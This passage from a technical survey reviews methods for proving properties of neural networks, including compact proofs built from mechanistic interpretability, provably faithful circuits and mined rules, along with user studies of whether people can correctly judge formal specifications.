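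With k = 5 and an average error of 0.02, uniformly random inputs give σ = 0 and a limit of 64%. If each feature has only about a 5% chance of differing from the explained input, σ is 3 and the limit is below 3%. The paper estimates the average error from samples, so this is also a form of probable agreement.

*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) also uses a statistical method, conformal prediction, to compute a lower bound on an explanation's faithfulness. According to the paper, certification of explanations "barely exists" compared with certification of predictions.

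Other papers use solvers to prove bounds. In *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025), the surrogate is a neural network that approximates the solution of an equation describing which states a system can reach. A solver proved that the network's loss, which bounds its error, stays below 0.3 throughout the domain. The solver then found a counterexample to a bound of 0.27, and after the network was trained further with that counterexample, the solver could prove a tighter bound. The solver limits how large the network can be.

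*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses surrogates to test whether a short program describes part of a transformer. It reports agreement on examples separately from agreement over a bounded domain. In one case, the program chose a double quotation mark where both the transformer and the surrogate chose a single one. The paper describes this approach as weaker than its main method because the proof is about the surrogate or a finite set of the transformer's outputs.

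A side-by-side proof also requires a mathematical description of both models. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) verifies an automatic braking system by replacing its camera with a model that generates images. The proofs hold for the system with generated images, but no formula describes the real camera, so the paper can only measure how closely the model matches it.

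### Close to the network, far from the truth

A surrogate can match a network closely and still predict the real outcome poorly. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear surrogate to its predictions. The surrogate accounted for 92% of the variance in the network's predictions, a fidelity R² of 0.92. Its R² for the real costs was much lower:

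| Model | Fitted to | R² for real costs |
|---|---|---|
| Network | real costs | 0.87 |
| Linear baseline | real costs | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate | the network's predictions | 0.67 |

Eshbaugh concludes that the surrogate misses the parts of the function that make the network more accurate. This explains why the surrogate does worse than the network, but not why it does worse than the baseline, which is also linear. If both linear models are exact least-squares fits on the same data, the surrogate can do worse than the baseline only when the network's errors follow a linear pattern, such as increasingly overestimating costs with age. If the network correctly predicted the average cost for each type of person, fitting a linear model to its predictions would give the same result as fitting one to the real costs, apart from sampling noise. The size of the gap may therefore be specific to this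 network, and the paper reports no spread over repeated runs for this dataset.

A second experiment used California house prices, with training data from the middle 80% of the income range. The surrogate's typical error was 0.199 higher than the network's in that range but 0.086 lower than the network's in the top 10%, because the network had become much less accurate there. Fidelity was about 0.65 in both ranges, so it could not be used to detect this reversal.

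Whether fidelity is the right goal depends on what the surrogate is for. An auditor looking for a network's mistakes needs a surrogate that reproduces them. A surrogate that predicts real prices better than the network does would hide some of those mistakes. Someone who wants to know what drives insurance costs, or to replace the network with a simple model, should fit a model to the real data and measure its accuracy on that data.

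If the surrogate stays within ε of the network throughout a region, its error on the real target is at most ε larger than the network's at every point there. An R² of 0.92 gives no such limit at any single point, and it means that the surrogate and the network typically differ by 28% of the standard deviation of the network's predictions.

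## Proofs built from an understanding of internal circuits

A surrogate can match a network closely without showing how the network reaches its outputs. Mechanistic interpretability studies how the network's own parts compute those outputs. Researchers in this field often look for a circuit, a subset of the network's components that accounts for a particular behaviour, and test it on sample inputs. Two lines of work replace those tests with proofs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) turns an explanation of a network into a guarantee of its accuracy. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses a verifier to find circuits that provably agree with the full network.

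### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer has a single attention head and no ReLU neurons. The head takes a weighted average of the information it reads from the four numbers, using positive weights that add up to 1. The transformer then scores all 64 possible answers and picks the one with the highest score. On average, the transformers are correct on 99.92% of all possible input sequences.

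According to Gross and colleagues' explanation, the head gives much more weight to larger numbers and copies what it attends to into the output. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4 before the weights are scaled to add up to 1. In the sequence 5, 3, 9, 7, the 9 gets about 92% of the weight and the 7 gets 8%. In the harder sequence 9, 8, 8, 8, the 9 still gets 53%. The order of the numbers and a direct path that carries the last number to the output, bypassing the head, both have little effect.

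The simplest way to prove the network's accuracy is to run it on all 64^4 sequences, about 16.8 million. This brute-force proof gives the exact accuracy, but each additional number in the sequence would multiply the computation required by more than 64.

Gross and colleagues look for shorter proofs. Each proof combines a program that computes a number from the network's weights with a mathematical argument that, for any network of this design, the number is never higher than the true accuracy. The explanation of the network's internals only guides how they write the program, so a wrong explanation leads to a low bound but never to a false one.

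### How understanding shortens the proof

The first shortcut uses the way attention averages information. To compare the right answer with one wrong answer, we take the difference between their scores and multiply it by the total weight before scaling. If we ignore order, the result T is a sum with one term for each number in the sequence, and it is positive exactly when the right answer beats the wrong one. For the sequence 9, 5, 3, 7:

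```
T(9, 5, 3, 7) = t9 + t5 + t3 + t7
              = ½·T(9, 5, 5, 7) + ½·T(9, 3, 3, 7)
```

If the network answers 9 for both sequences on the second line, it must also answer 9 for the sequence on the first. So we only need to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Gross and colleagues allow for the effect of order by assuming the worst possible order.

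This "cubic" proof needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force and guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3%. The guarantee is lower than the network's true accuracy partly because a failure on one of the simple sequences excludes from the guarantee every sequence that relies on it, even those the network answers correctly.

The "sub-cubic" proofs avoid checking every combination of three numbers. Because small numbers get so little weight, a proof can group all those well below the largest and treat every number in the group as the worst one. It also bounds parts of the calculation separately, which can make the overall bound much looser. For example, suppose y is 0 or 10, z is 0 or 1, and we want a lower bound on the sum of y and 10 − y + z. The sum is never below 10, but minimising the two parts separately gives 0 + 0 = 0, because the first part uses y = 0 and the second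 uses y = 10.

We can fix this by moving the second part's average over z, which is 10.5 − y, into the first part. The first part is then always 10.5 and what remains of the second part is at least −0.5, so the bound is 10. Gross and colleagues call this the "mean+diff trick". It doubles the accuracy that the sub-cubic proof guarantees, with about the same amount of computation.

| Proof | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
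|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the mean+diff trick | 2^21 | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, simplified attention | 2^22 | 67.5% |
| Sub-cubic, simplified attention and direct path | 2^21 | 61.0% |

Gross and colleagues also count how many numbers each proof leaves unexplained. The brute-force proof uses no explanation of the model, so it leaves 2^30, which is 64 scores for each of the 64^4 sequences. The cubic proof leaves about 2^14 and the others 2^12 or 2^13.

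They conclude that shorter proofs both require and provide more understanding. In the table, though, nearly all the reduction in operations comes from the first two steps. The last two rows use more of the explanation and give weaker bounds, without clearly reducing the number of operations for networks of this size. The operation counts also exclude the work of finding the explanation and designing the proof.

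### Small errors that a proof has to add up

The attention scores before scaling form a 64 × 64 table, with a row for each possible last number and a column for each number the head can attend to. If the explanation were exactly right, every row would contain the same rising sequence. A standard decomposition splits the table into patterns of decreasing strength. The first pattern is this rising sequence, which is about 620 times as strong as the second.

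Gross and colleagues found that the same type of proof tended to give better bounds for networks where this ratio was higher. The explanation is more faithful to these networks, so the proof has to allow for less error. The ratio accounted for 41% of the variation in the bounds for the type of proof with the clearest trend.

The remaining errors are small but hard to handle, because a proof must cover the case where they combine in the worst possible way. If we add 100 independent errors of +1 or −1, the total is typically about 10 in size. A proof based only on the size of each error must allow for a total of 100.

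The attention table is a product of four matrices. Approximating the finished table by its main pattern leaves little error. But when Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy guarantee became worthless. The direct path had a similar problem. One proof guaranteed 63% accuracy with a careful bound on the part the approximation left out, but only 0.0003% with a cruder bound.

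Gross and colleagues suspect that why such errors don't build up in a real network often has no short explanation. They suggest that future work could estimate what typically happens instead of proving a bound on the worst case, though this would give up the strict guarantee.

### Extensions to ReLU neurons and other tasks

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied transformers with 512 ReLU neurons that add two numbers and output the remainder after division by 59. Earlier researchers had found that such networks represent numbers as angles, but they hadn't explained how the ReLU layer combines them. Yip and colleagues found that it approximates an integral, taken over φ from −π to π:

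```
∫ ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ  =  (2/3)·cos(k(a + b − c))
```

Here a and b are the inputs, c is a possible answer, and k is one of a few frequencies the network uses. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer. Each neuron adds one rectangle to an estimate of the area under the curve. Because the curve's steepness is limited, we can bound the error of each rectangle from its width and position alone. The bound holds for every a, b and c, and computing it doesn't require running the network on any input.

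For the main network, the error bounds were between 48% and 70% of the integral's average size, depending on the frequency, while the actual errors were 3% to 5%. Some rectangles are too large and others too small, so their errors partly cancel, but Yip and colleagues had no quick way to account for this. Their result covers only the ReLU layer's main calculation and gives no guarantee about how often the network answers correctly.

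Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, did obtain accuracy guarantees for networks with ReLU neurons. Their networks take two of the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects and output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as applying both. The proof works as follows:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
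2. Run it once. Because of its symmetry, the correct answer leads by the same margin for every pair of inputs.
3. For each pair, bound how far the real network's scores can be from the idealised ones.
4. Count the pairs for which this distance is smaller than the margin. The real network must be right on all of them.

The program took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds to run the network on all 14,400 pairs. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks and nothing for about half of the 100. Wu and colleagues inspected the networks and found that 45 did not follow the explanation, for example because they lacked some of the neurons needed for the symmetry. The average guarantee was practically zero for these 45 and 91.7% for the other 55.

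They also wrote a proof based on an earlier explanation of the same kind of network, but it never guaranteed an accuracy above 0%. They don't treat this as a refutation of the explanation, because the guarantee may be low only because they made the proof more pessimistic than necessary. A high guarantee, however, is strong evidence for an explanation.

In all of these studies, researchers had to design a proof by hand for each task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines a way to automate this step with a crosscoder, a model that learns to reconstruct the activations of many layers from a single list of features. The proof bounds the error one layer at a time. Each layer can multiply the existing error by some factor and then add its own. If the factor is 2 and each layer adds 0.1, the bound grows from 0.1 to 0.3, 0.7 and 1.5 over four layers.

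Much of the new error comes from features that act on the same neuron. The proof keeps only the feature with the largest effect on each neuron and counts the others as error. In a small language model that writes stories, the largest feature accounted for only 30% of the total effect on average. Penalising overlap during the crosscoder's training raised this share to 60%, and the crosscoder reconstructed the activations almost as well as before. The resulting bounds are informative for single ReLU layers but not for the full model, and the paper concludes that the method isn't yet practical for large models.

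### Circuits that provably agree with the network

Hadad and colleagues start with a trained network and a few inputs, and look for a small set of components (neurons or convolutional filters, depending on the network) that can reproduce the network's output. When they remove a component from the circuit, they have to replace its output with another value, commonly zero or the component's average. Researchers call this patching.

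They define three guarantees:

- **Input robustness:** with the removed components fixed at chosen values, the circuit's output stays within a tolerance δ of the full network's output for every input in a region.
- **Patching robustness:** for each of the given inputs, the circuit's output stays within δ of the full network's output when the removed components take any values that some input in the region would produce.
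- **Minimality:** the circuit contains no unnecessary components, in one of several senses.

The running example shows how input-robustness and patching-robustness differ. In the box with x1 from 0 to 1 and x2 from −1 to −0.5, y1 equals 0.5a − 0.2b, and b ranges from 0 to 0.5. Removing neuron b by fixing its output at 0.25 changes y1 by at most 0.05 anywhere in the box, so the circuit is input-robust for δ = 0.05. At (0.5, −0.75), however, b is 0 and y1 is 0.625. Replacing b with 0.5, a value it takes elsewhere in the box, lowers y1 by 0.1 to 0.525, so the circuit is not patching-robust for δ = 0.05.

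To check input robustness, a verifier compares the circuit and the network side by side, as it would for a surrogate. For patching robustness, the circuit receives one of the given inputs, while the full network receives any input from the region and passes its values for the removed components to the circuit.

The search for a circuit uses the same deletion algorithm as the search for an explanation, but it removes components instead of freeing features, working from the last layer to the first.

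### Four kinds of minimality

Deletion is less reliable for circuits than for explanations because adding a component can make a circuit worse, whereas fixing an additional feature can't invalidate an abductive explanation. Hadad and colleagues give the example of a network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x for x between 0 and 1, which always equals x. Replacing any one of the three terms with zero changes the output, so the deletion algorithm keeps them all, even though removing both ReLU terms together would still leave x.

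They therefore distinguish four kinds of minimal circuit, from weakest to strongest:

| Kind | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | removing at least one of the components breaks the guarantee |
| Locally minimal | removing any single component breaks it |
| Subset-minimal | removing any group of components breaks it |
| Cardinally minimal | no circuit with fewer components meets it |

One pass of the deletion algorithm is only guaranteed to reach a quasi-minimal circuit at some point during the search. Repeating it until nothing changes gives a locally minimal circuit. Hadad and colleagues prove that one pass gives a subset-minimal circuit if adding components can never break the guarantee. They show that this condition holds when the circuit must satisfy input and patching robustness together, the patching region contains the input region, and any values that components take on different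 inputs can also occur together on a single input.

That last condition is very hard to meet because a network's earlier layers determine its later ones. We generally can't combine the first layer's values from one input with a later neuron's value from another. The condition would hold if each component could vary independently over its own range, but the circuit would then have to pass a stricter test.

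Under the same assumption, hitting sets give a lower bound on the size of the smallest circuit, much as they do for explanations. On 50 MNIST images, none of the circuits was smaller than this bound, and some matched it.

### Comparison with sampled circuits

The experiments used α,β-CROWN and four small networks. For each circuit, Hadad and colleagues took three inputs and required agreement on all inputs within a small radius of any of the three. They then searched again, checking agreement only on the three inputs, and tested whether the resulting circuits were also robust. The table shows average circuit sizes for input robustness, with removed components set to zero.

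| Network | Components | Radius | Sampled circuit | Share robust | Proved circuit | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 0.015 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 min |
| MNIST | 34 neurons | 0.01 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 min |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 0.001 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 min |
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 filters | 0.005 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 min |

(The paper gives 31 neurons for MNIST, but its layers of 13, 11 and 10 add up to 34.)

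The sampled searches took less than a second, and the proved circuits were only slightly larger. But testing only three inputs is a weak baseline. The search keeps removing components as long as the error at those inputs stays within the tolerance, so it can easily end with a circuit that barely passes. Also testing random points around each input might have produced more robust circuits with little extra computation, though still without a proof.

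The small difference in size also depends on the settings. When Hadad and colleagues increased the MNIST radius from 0.01 to 0.05, the proved circuits grew to an average of 28.8 of the network's 34 neurons.

The results also depend on how agreement is defined. The criterion used for the three classifiers in the table limits only the change in the correct class's score, so the circuit may still predict a different class. A separate MNIST test required the circuit to keep the correct class's score above the highest score of any other class by at least half the original margin. Under this requirement, the proved circuits averaged 12.0 neurons and the sampled ones 5.2, and 73% of the sampled circuits were robust.

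For patching robustness, 33% to 63% of the circuits found with zero or average values passed the verifier's test, depending on the network and method. The proved circuits were again similar in size. On CIFAR-10 they kept about 66 of the 72 filters and took an average of 90 minutes to find.

### What the proofs leave to human judgement

Compact proofs apply to the whole task but need a known right answer for every input. The guarantee is also an average over all sequences, which Gross and colleagues count equally, so someone who mostly entered numbers close together might see far more errors than the guarantee suggests. A proved circuit doesn't require known answers, so the method suits image classifiers, but the proof covers only a small region around a few inputs. The circuit can also reproduce the network's mistakes in that region.

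Neither type of proof shows that people correctly understand what the components do. Yip and colleagues proved their error bounds for an incomplete explanation. It predicted that the scores would shrink for certain pairs of inputs, but a simpler formula without this effect matched the scores better (an R² of 0.98 versus 0.86). They then found that the neurons also use a weaker second frequency, which compensates for the effect.

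Two explanations can also seem to fit the same network. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) say that the two earlier accounts of the rearrangement networks contradict each other, and they consider compact proofs a promising way to compare explanations. Jaburi also co-wrote the study that tested one of those accounts with a proof and found that both correctly described properties of individual neurons but not how the neurons work together.

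Hadad and colleagues' circuits are lists of components with no description. The proved circuit for one picture of a bird includes a filter that the sampled circuit leaves out. This filter responds strongly to the lower part of the image, where most of an adversarial change falls, and Hadad and colleagues suggest it may help stabilise the output. The verifier proved that the circuit stays close to the network, but it did not test their explanation of the filter.

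## Whether proved properties help people understand or audit a model

A proof shows that a mined property is true of the network, but someone still has to use the property to predict what the network will do, find its faults, or decide whether to approve it for service. Predicting requires a reader to apply the property correctly to new inputs, and finding faults also requires them to notice when it describes bad behaviour. Approval is harder to support, because reviewers must be likely to reject bad properties, and the properties they accept must cover most of the situations the network will face.

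Experiments on people provide little evidence for any of these uses. A limited search found no user study of abductive explanations, and the most relevant controlled experiment is about robots.

### Sixty-two people check a robot's rules

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether people can tell what a formal specification allows. Their 62 participants judged specifications for a blue team of robots playing capture the flag on a grid. To win, the blue team had to bring a flag back to its home area while avoiding any red robots, which never moved.

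The specifications used signal temporal logic, a language for stating what must hold throughout a period or at some point during it. A specification was valid if every plan that satisfied it would win the game. Suppose a robot starts at home, and its specification requires it to be at the flag at some point in the first 10 steps and at home at some point in the first 20. The robot is already at home at step 0, so it could satisfy both conditions by walking to the flag and staying there, which would not win the game. The specification is therefore invalid, but a person who thinks only of fetching the flag and returning will accept it.

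After instructions and practice questions with feedback, each participant judged 30 cases drawn from a set of 60. For each case, they chose between "valid", "invalid because no plan can satisfy it" and "invalid because blue could lose", and rated their confidence. The specifications appeared as formulas, indented English text or decision trees. Participants earned more for correct answers.

Participants answered 45% of the cases correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among the three answers would score 33%, but half of the specifications were valid, so always answering "valid" would score about 50%. The scoring was stricter than a yes/no test because participants who rightly rejected a specification but gave the wrong reason got no credit.

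Participants usually judged specifications to be valid, even those that let blue lose. The effect was large for both valid and invalid specifications. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have stopped after finding one winning plan, when they needed to consider every plan. The researchers find this bias especially worrying because it makes people likely to miss failures.

Participants with more experience in formal methods scored slightly higher (a correlation of 0.28). The 13 participants who rated themselves as familiar with formal methods were very confident whether they were right or wrong. The other 49 were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful in practice.

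The format made no significant difference to accuracy, although participants preferred the English text, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the whole problem. Complexity had no significant effect either, but the specifications were all fairly short, at 17 to 49 symbols.

Siu and colleagues also searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 on temporal logic and interpretability. Of the 25 that claimed formal specifications were interpretable, three cited social-science research in support, and none had tested the claim on anyone other than its authors.

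In a follow-up, also called *STL*, Hurley et al. (2024) tried active learning, in which people work through problems themselves. Participants averaged 65% accuracy, with no significant difference between those given no active learning, active learning, or active learning with feedback. The teaching method therefore doesn't explain why accuracy was higher than in the first study.

### From robot plans to mined properties

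These experiments concerned robot plans, and no participant read a property mined from a neural network. Siu and colleagues also decline to apply their figures directly to real-world robot validation, where people would have more training, know the system better and face worse consequences for mistakes.

The tasks differ in ways that favour mined properties. A box of input ranges is easier to read than a temporal formula because it has no conditions about time. The verifier has also already checked every input that meets the precondition, which is part of what the participants had to do themselves. The reader only has to judge whether the proved output is acceptable throughout the region.

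That judgement still has to cover every case in the region, and the bias towards "valid" could easily affect it. A reviewer who reads "advise clear of conflict when the intruder is in this range" may picture a typical encounter, find the advice sensible and approve the property without considering the closest and fastest intruder it covers.

Evidence suggests that the bias isn't specific to one task. Siu and colleagues reanalysed data from students and researchers who judged whether sequences of events satisfied a formula in a related logic. In most comparisons, participants were also better at recognising matches than mismatches. Earlier research on the specification language Z found the same bias in trained computer scientists. When a specification referred to familiar objects, they tended to fall back on informal reasoning about those objects. Readable input names could therefore make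 a property easier to follow but its exceptions easier to overlook.

The exact scores are less likely to carry over, because accuracy depends heavily on who is reading and what they have to work out. In a study that Siu and colleagues cite, students on a formal methods course correctly interpreted Z symbols 89% of the time, logical implications 79% of the time and incomplete operations 63% of the time.

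### What other explanation studies measured

Studies of other kinds of explanation give some idea of what to expect from proved properties. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann et al., 2022) surveys 97 papers that tested explanations of AI models on people. Explanations tended to improve subjective understanding (how well people feel they understand a model), but had mixed effects on objective understanding, which researchers can measure by asking people to predict the model's output.

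The objective measure corresponds to the first use of a mined property, which is predicting what the network will do. Many of the surveyed papers build on methods such as LIME and SHAP, which don't provide proofs, so the results don't show how well people would do with a proved explanation. A proof removes the risk that the explanation is false, but people may still apply a true explanation to the wrong cases. They may also think they understand it when they don't, as the confident experts in the capture-the-flag study did.

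Mined properties might be easier to understand because each one stands alone, so a reader can use it without knowing the others. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) cites a 2016 user study that compared decision sets, in which each if-then rule also stands alone, with rule lists, in which a rule applies only if no earlier rule does. People described a model's local decision boundaries faster and more accurately with decision sets. The evidence is indirect, because the rules in that study weren't conditions on a network's neurons.

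Rong and colleagues report that interactive models improve understanding and other measures. A verifier could make mined properties interactive by letting readers change a range and check whether the property still holds. On a small network like ACAS Xu, the check might be fast enough for this to work.

### Naming what a neuron pattern detects

Prophecy's rules usually end in a prediction, such as "the network outputs 2". Feature-guided analysis, which some of the same researchers introduced in 2023, replaces the prediction with something a person can see in the image. For example, one rule might be that if one neuron's value is at most 0.68 and another's is at most 0.34, the image contains a runway centre line.

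The method needs images that people have labelled with such features. Like Prophecy, it mines rules with a decision tree, and for each feature it picks the rule that matches the most training images. The rules are tested on separate images rather than proved, because no verifier can determine whether an arbitrary set of pixels shows a centre line.

Formica, Gregis and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks*, replicated the study on different data because the original aircraft images and code weren't available. The table gives average results on test images, with the original study's results in the first two rows. Precision is the share of rule-matching images that have the feature, and recall is the share of images with the feature that match the rule.

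| Data | Examples of features | Conditions per rule | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft taxiing | centre line, shadow, skid marks | 3.5 | 77% | 62% |
| Street scenes | moving pedestrian, parked vehicle | 18.1 | 74% | 32% |
| MNIST | single digits, groups of digits | 23.4 | 99.6% | 60% |
| Lymphoma images | cancer subtypes, pairs of subtypes | 14.0 | 99.4% | 46% |

The best taxiing rules performed well, but others failed badly. A rule with four conditions matched every test image with a visible centre line, and 93% of the images it matched had one. Only 13.5% of the images that matched the rule for an aircraft on the centre line showed an aircraft there. The original dataset had only 450 images, so some rules were based on very few examples.

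Formica and colleagues conclude that their higher precision supports wider use of the method, but their test was easier in an important respect. The original study included some features that the network wasn't required to output, such as shadows and skid marks on the runway. In the replication, all the features were the network's own output classes or groups of them. Many of the MNIST rules even use a ten-neuron layer whose neurons appear to be the class scores, so the rule for 5 begins by requiring a high value for neuron 5. For the lymphoma images, a network of the same design supplied the class labels, and the researchers kept only the images it classified with a score above 95%. These results show that simple rules can reproduce a network's classes precisely, but they provide little evidence about whether neuron patterns match concepts that a person would use.

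Formica and colleagues also suggest that the network doesn't reason the way humans do. They mined a rule for each of the 375 possible groups of two, three or four digits. The ten groups with the highest recall included 1 and 6, which look less alike, but none of the groups they had chosen for visual similarity, such as 2 and 7.

The ranking is weak evidence for this. The tenth-best group had a recall of 94.3% on the training images, compared with 93.4% for the paper's group of digits with straight lines and 92.5% for 2 and 7. Recall also changes when the network is trained again. For 2 and 7, it was 75% before the same network design was retrained for this experiment. Several groups in the top ten do contain digits that look alike, including 0 and 6, 4 and 9, and 1 and 7.

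Even a precise rule shows only that the neurons carry information about a feature. The network might detect shadows on the runway without using them to estimate position. To connect shadows to the output, we could look for a neuron pattern that matches images with shadows and for which a verifier can prove a property of the output. An engineer could then check whether the proved behaviour is acceptable when there are shadows.

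### Using mined rules as an alarm

A program can also apply mined rules without anyone having to read them. For example, a runtime monitor checks a network's predictions during use and raises an alarm when one appears to be wrong. To build one with Prophecy, we mine rules for correct and incorrect predictions at several layers. For each new input, the rules at each layer are used to classify the prediction as correct or incorrect, and the monitor uses the majority result.

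*Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues, 2024) compares this monitor with two others. SelfChecker compares a new input's activations with those of the training data, and DeepInfer derives conditions on the data from the network itself. The researchers, who include two of Prophecy's developers, tested the monitors on 29 small networks for tabular data, such as credit applications, and one CIFAR-10 image classifier. None of the mined rules had been proved.

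They scored the monitors with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if every verdict is right, 0 for random verdicts and −1 if every verdict is wrong. Prophecy averaged 0.31 on the tabular data and 0.06 on CIFAR-10. They attributed the low CIFAR-10 score to having too few misclassified training images to learn from. With a balanced training set, the score rose to 0.50.

There seems to be an error in the published counts for Prophecy and DeepInfer. A "true" positive or negative should be a case where the monitor's verdict was right. For all 30 networks, the true positives and true negatives instead add up to exactly the number of inputs that the network classified correctly. The tables therefore appear to count an alarm as true when the network was right, which makes it a false alarm. Swapping the true and false positives gives these scores:

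| Monitor and data | Published score | Score after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Prophecy, tabular data (average) | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Prophecy, CIFAR-10 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Prophecy, CIFAR-10, balanced training | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| DeepInfer, CIFAR-10 | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| SelfChecker, CIFAR-10 | 0.68 | no swap needed |

With balanced training, Prophecy flagged 2,934 of 10,000 test images and caught 1,423 of the network's 1,955 errors, or 73%. About half of its alarms were false. SelfChecker caught somewhat fewer errors (64%), but only 16% of its alarms were false. The mined rules clearly contain some information about when the network fails, but a system that stopped for every Prophecy alarm would stop unnecessarily on about 15% of all images.

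Gopinath and colleagues describe other ways for programs to use mined rules to find or fix faults. The tool NNrepair uses rules for correct behaviour to guide changes to a faulty network's weights. AntidoteRT mines patterns from clean and deliberately poisoned inputs, then uses them to detect poisoned inputs at runtime. The rules can also help measure how varied a set of tests is. Developers can judge such tools by how many faults they find, so the rules don't need to be readable for these uses.

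### Too long, too narrow or without meaning

When people have to read the rules, length is a problem. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* cites George Miller's 1956 argument that people can hold about seven items in working memory. The MNIST rules in the replication had 23 conditions on average and up to 52, and many proved explanations of MNIST images contain well over 100 pixels. Formica and colleagues describe their rules as compact enough that engineers could probably interpret them, but they did not test this.

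Izza and colleagues call size arguably the most visible drawback of abductive explanations, and *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* lists making explanations interpretable to decision makers among the field's current research efforts. Ignatiev and colleagues write that small explanations are "generally accepted" as easier to understand. This is plausible, but it leaves open how small an explanation needs to be.

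Miller's limit applies to meaningful chunks, so the number of conditions can overstate the difficulty. The nine letters CIAFBINSA are easy to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA, and a person may similarly see 50 neighbouring pixels as a single stroke. But a proved explanation often includes scattered background pixels that don't form a shape, and conditions on 23 neurons don't group into anything familiar. Some explanations are short enough without grouping. The boxes for ACAS Xu have only five ranges, and the explanations of a politician's predicted party used three to five votes. Even these may be hard to use correctly, since the short specifications in the capture-the-flag study were difficult too.

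Another objection is that many properties cover too few inputs to be worth reading. This matters more for approving a network than for finding faults, because one narrow property can reveal a serious fault, while even a thousand may not justify approval. In the replication, average recall on MNIST ranged from 60% to 82% across three networks, and on the lymphoma images it rose from 46% to 84% with a different version of the network. Developers may therefore be able to choose a network partly for how well its rules cover the data. They could also let the network act alone only where an accepted property applies, and use a simpler system or a person elsewhere.

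Conditions on neurons pose a more basic problem because experts can't interpret them directly. An aviation expert can't say whether "neuron 14 on, neuron 31 off" should lead to a left turn until someone translates the condition into ranges of inputs or named features. The translated rule may cover fewer cases or no longer be proved. A monitor can use the original rule without translation, but then nobody has reviewed what it means.

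### A specification copied from the model

The most serious objection is that mined properties are circular. They come from the network's own behaviour, so the network satisfies them even when it is wrong, as when it labels the images in the box around a 1 as 2s.

A theoretical result in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* supports the objection. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) conclude that, without assumptions about what people already know or believe, explanations may improve people's understanding of where the model's decision boundaries are, but not of where they should be or where the model errs. A proof about the model covers only what the model does, and identifying an error also requires knowing what it should do.

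But someone with that outside knowledge can judge whether the model should have a mined property. Gopinath and colleagues call the rules "likely specifications", which leaves room for a person to accept or reject them. An expert who couldn't write a complete specification might still recognise that a particular piece of advice is dangerous.

Expert review works only if experts reject the properties that describe faults. Suppose that 10 of 100 mined properties describe faults, and that a reviewer accepts 70% of these and 90% of the rest. The reviewer accepts 7 properties that describe faults and 81 that don't, so 8% of the accepted properties describe faults, compared with 10% before the review. If the reviewer accepted only 20% of the properties that describe faults, the share would fall to 2.4%.

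Experts reviewed the ACAS Xu properties favourably, but this is hard to interpret because there is no evidence that they would have noticed a faulty one. Gopinath and colleagues write that NASA, Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration have explored Prophecy and its applications, but they don't describe a regulator accepting a mined property as evidence for approval.

An audit could be designed to make rejection easier. Siu and colleagues suggest asking people which of several specifications is valid, instead of whether a particular one is, and showing concrete examples alongside the formal statement. For a collision-avoidance network, an audit along these lines might go as follows:

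1. Mine properties from the network and prove them. Keep those that can be stated as ranges of distance, angle, heading and speed, and record exactly which region each proof covers.
2. Show an expert the ranges without the network's advice. Include several encounters from different parts of the region, especially its extremes, and ask which advisories would be acceptable in all of them.
3. Compare the expert's answer with the proved output. If the expert would accept different advice in different parts of the region, split it and ask again.
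4. Mix in some test items whose correct answers other experts have already agreed on, including regions where no single advisory is safe. Use them to estimate how often the reviewer misses a problem.
5. Treat each rejected property as a possible fault. The region supplies as many examples as the developers need to reproduce the behaviour and retrain the network.
6. Turn each accepted property into a written requirement, and report how much of the expected traffic the accepted properties cover.

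Hiding the network's advice in step 2 makes the expert produce an answer instead of approving one, which should reduce the bias towards "valid", though nobody appears to have tested this on mined properties. The audit would still need hand-written requirements and ordinary tests for encounters the mined properties don't cover.

The accepted requirements would no longer be circular in the original sense, because an expert would have endorsed them independently of the network's answer. When developers retrain the network, a verifier can check the new version against the same ranges and advisories.
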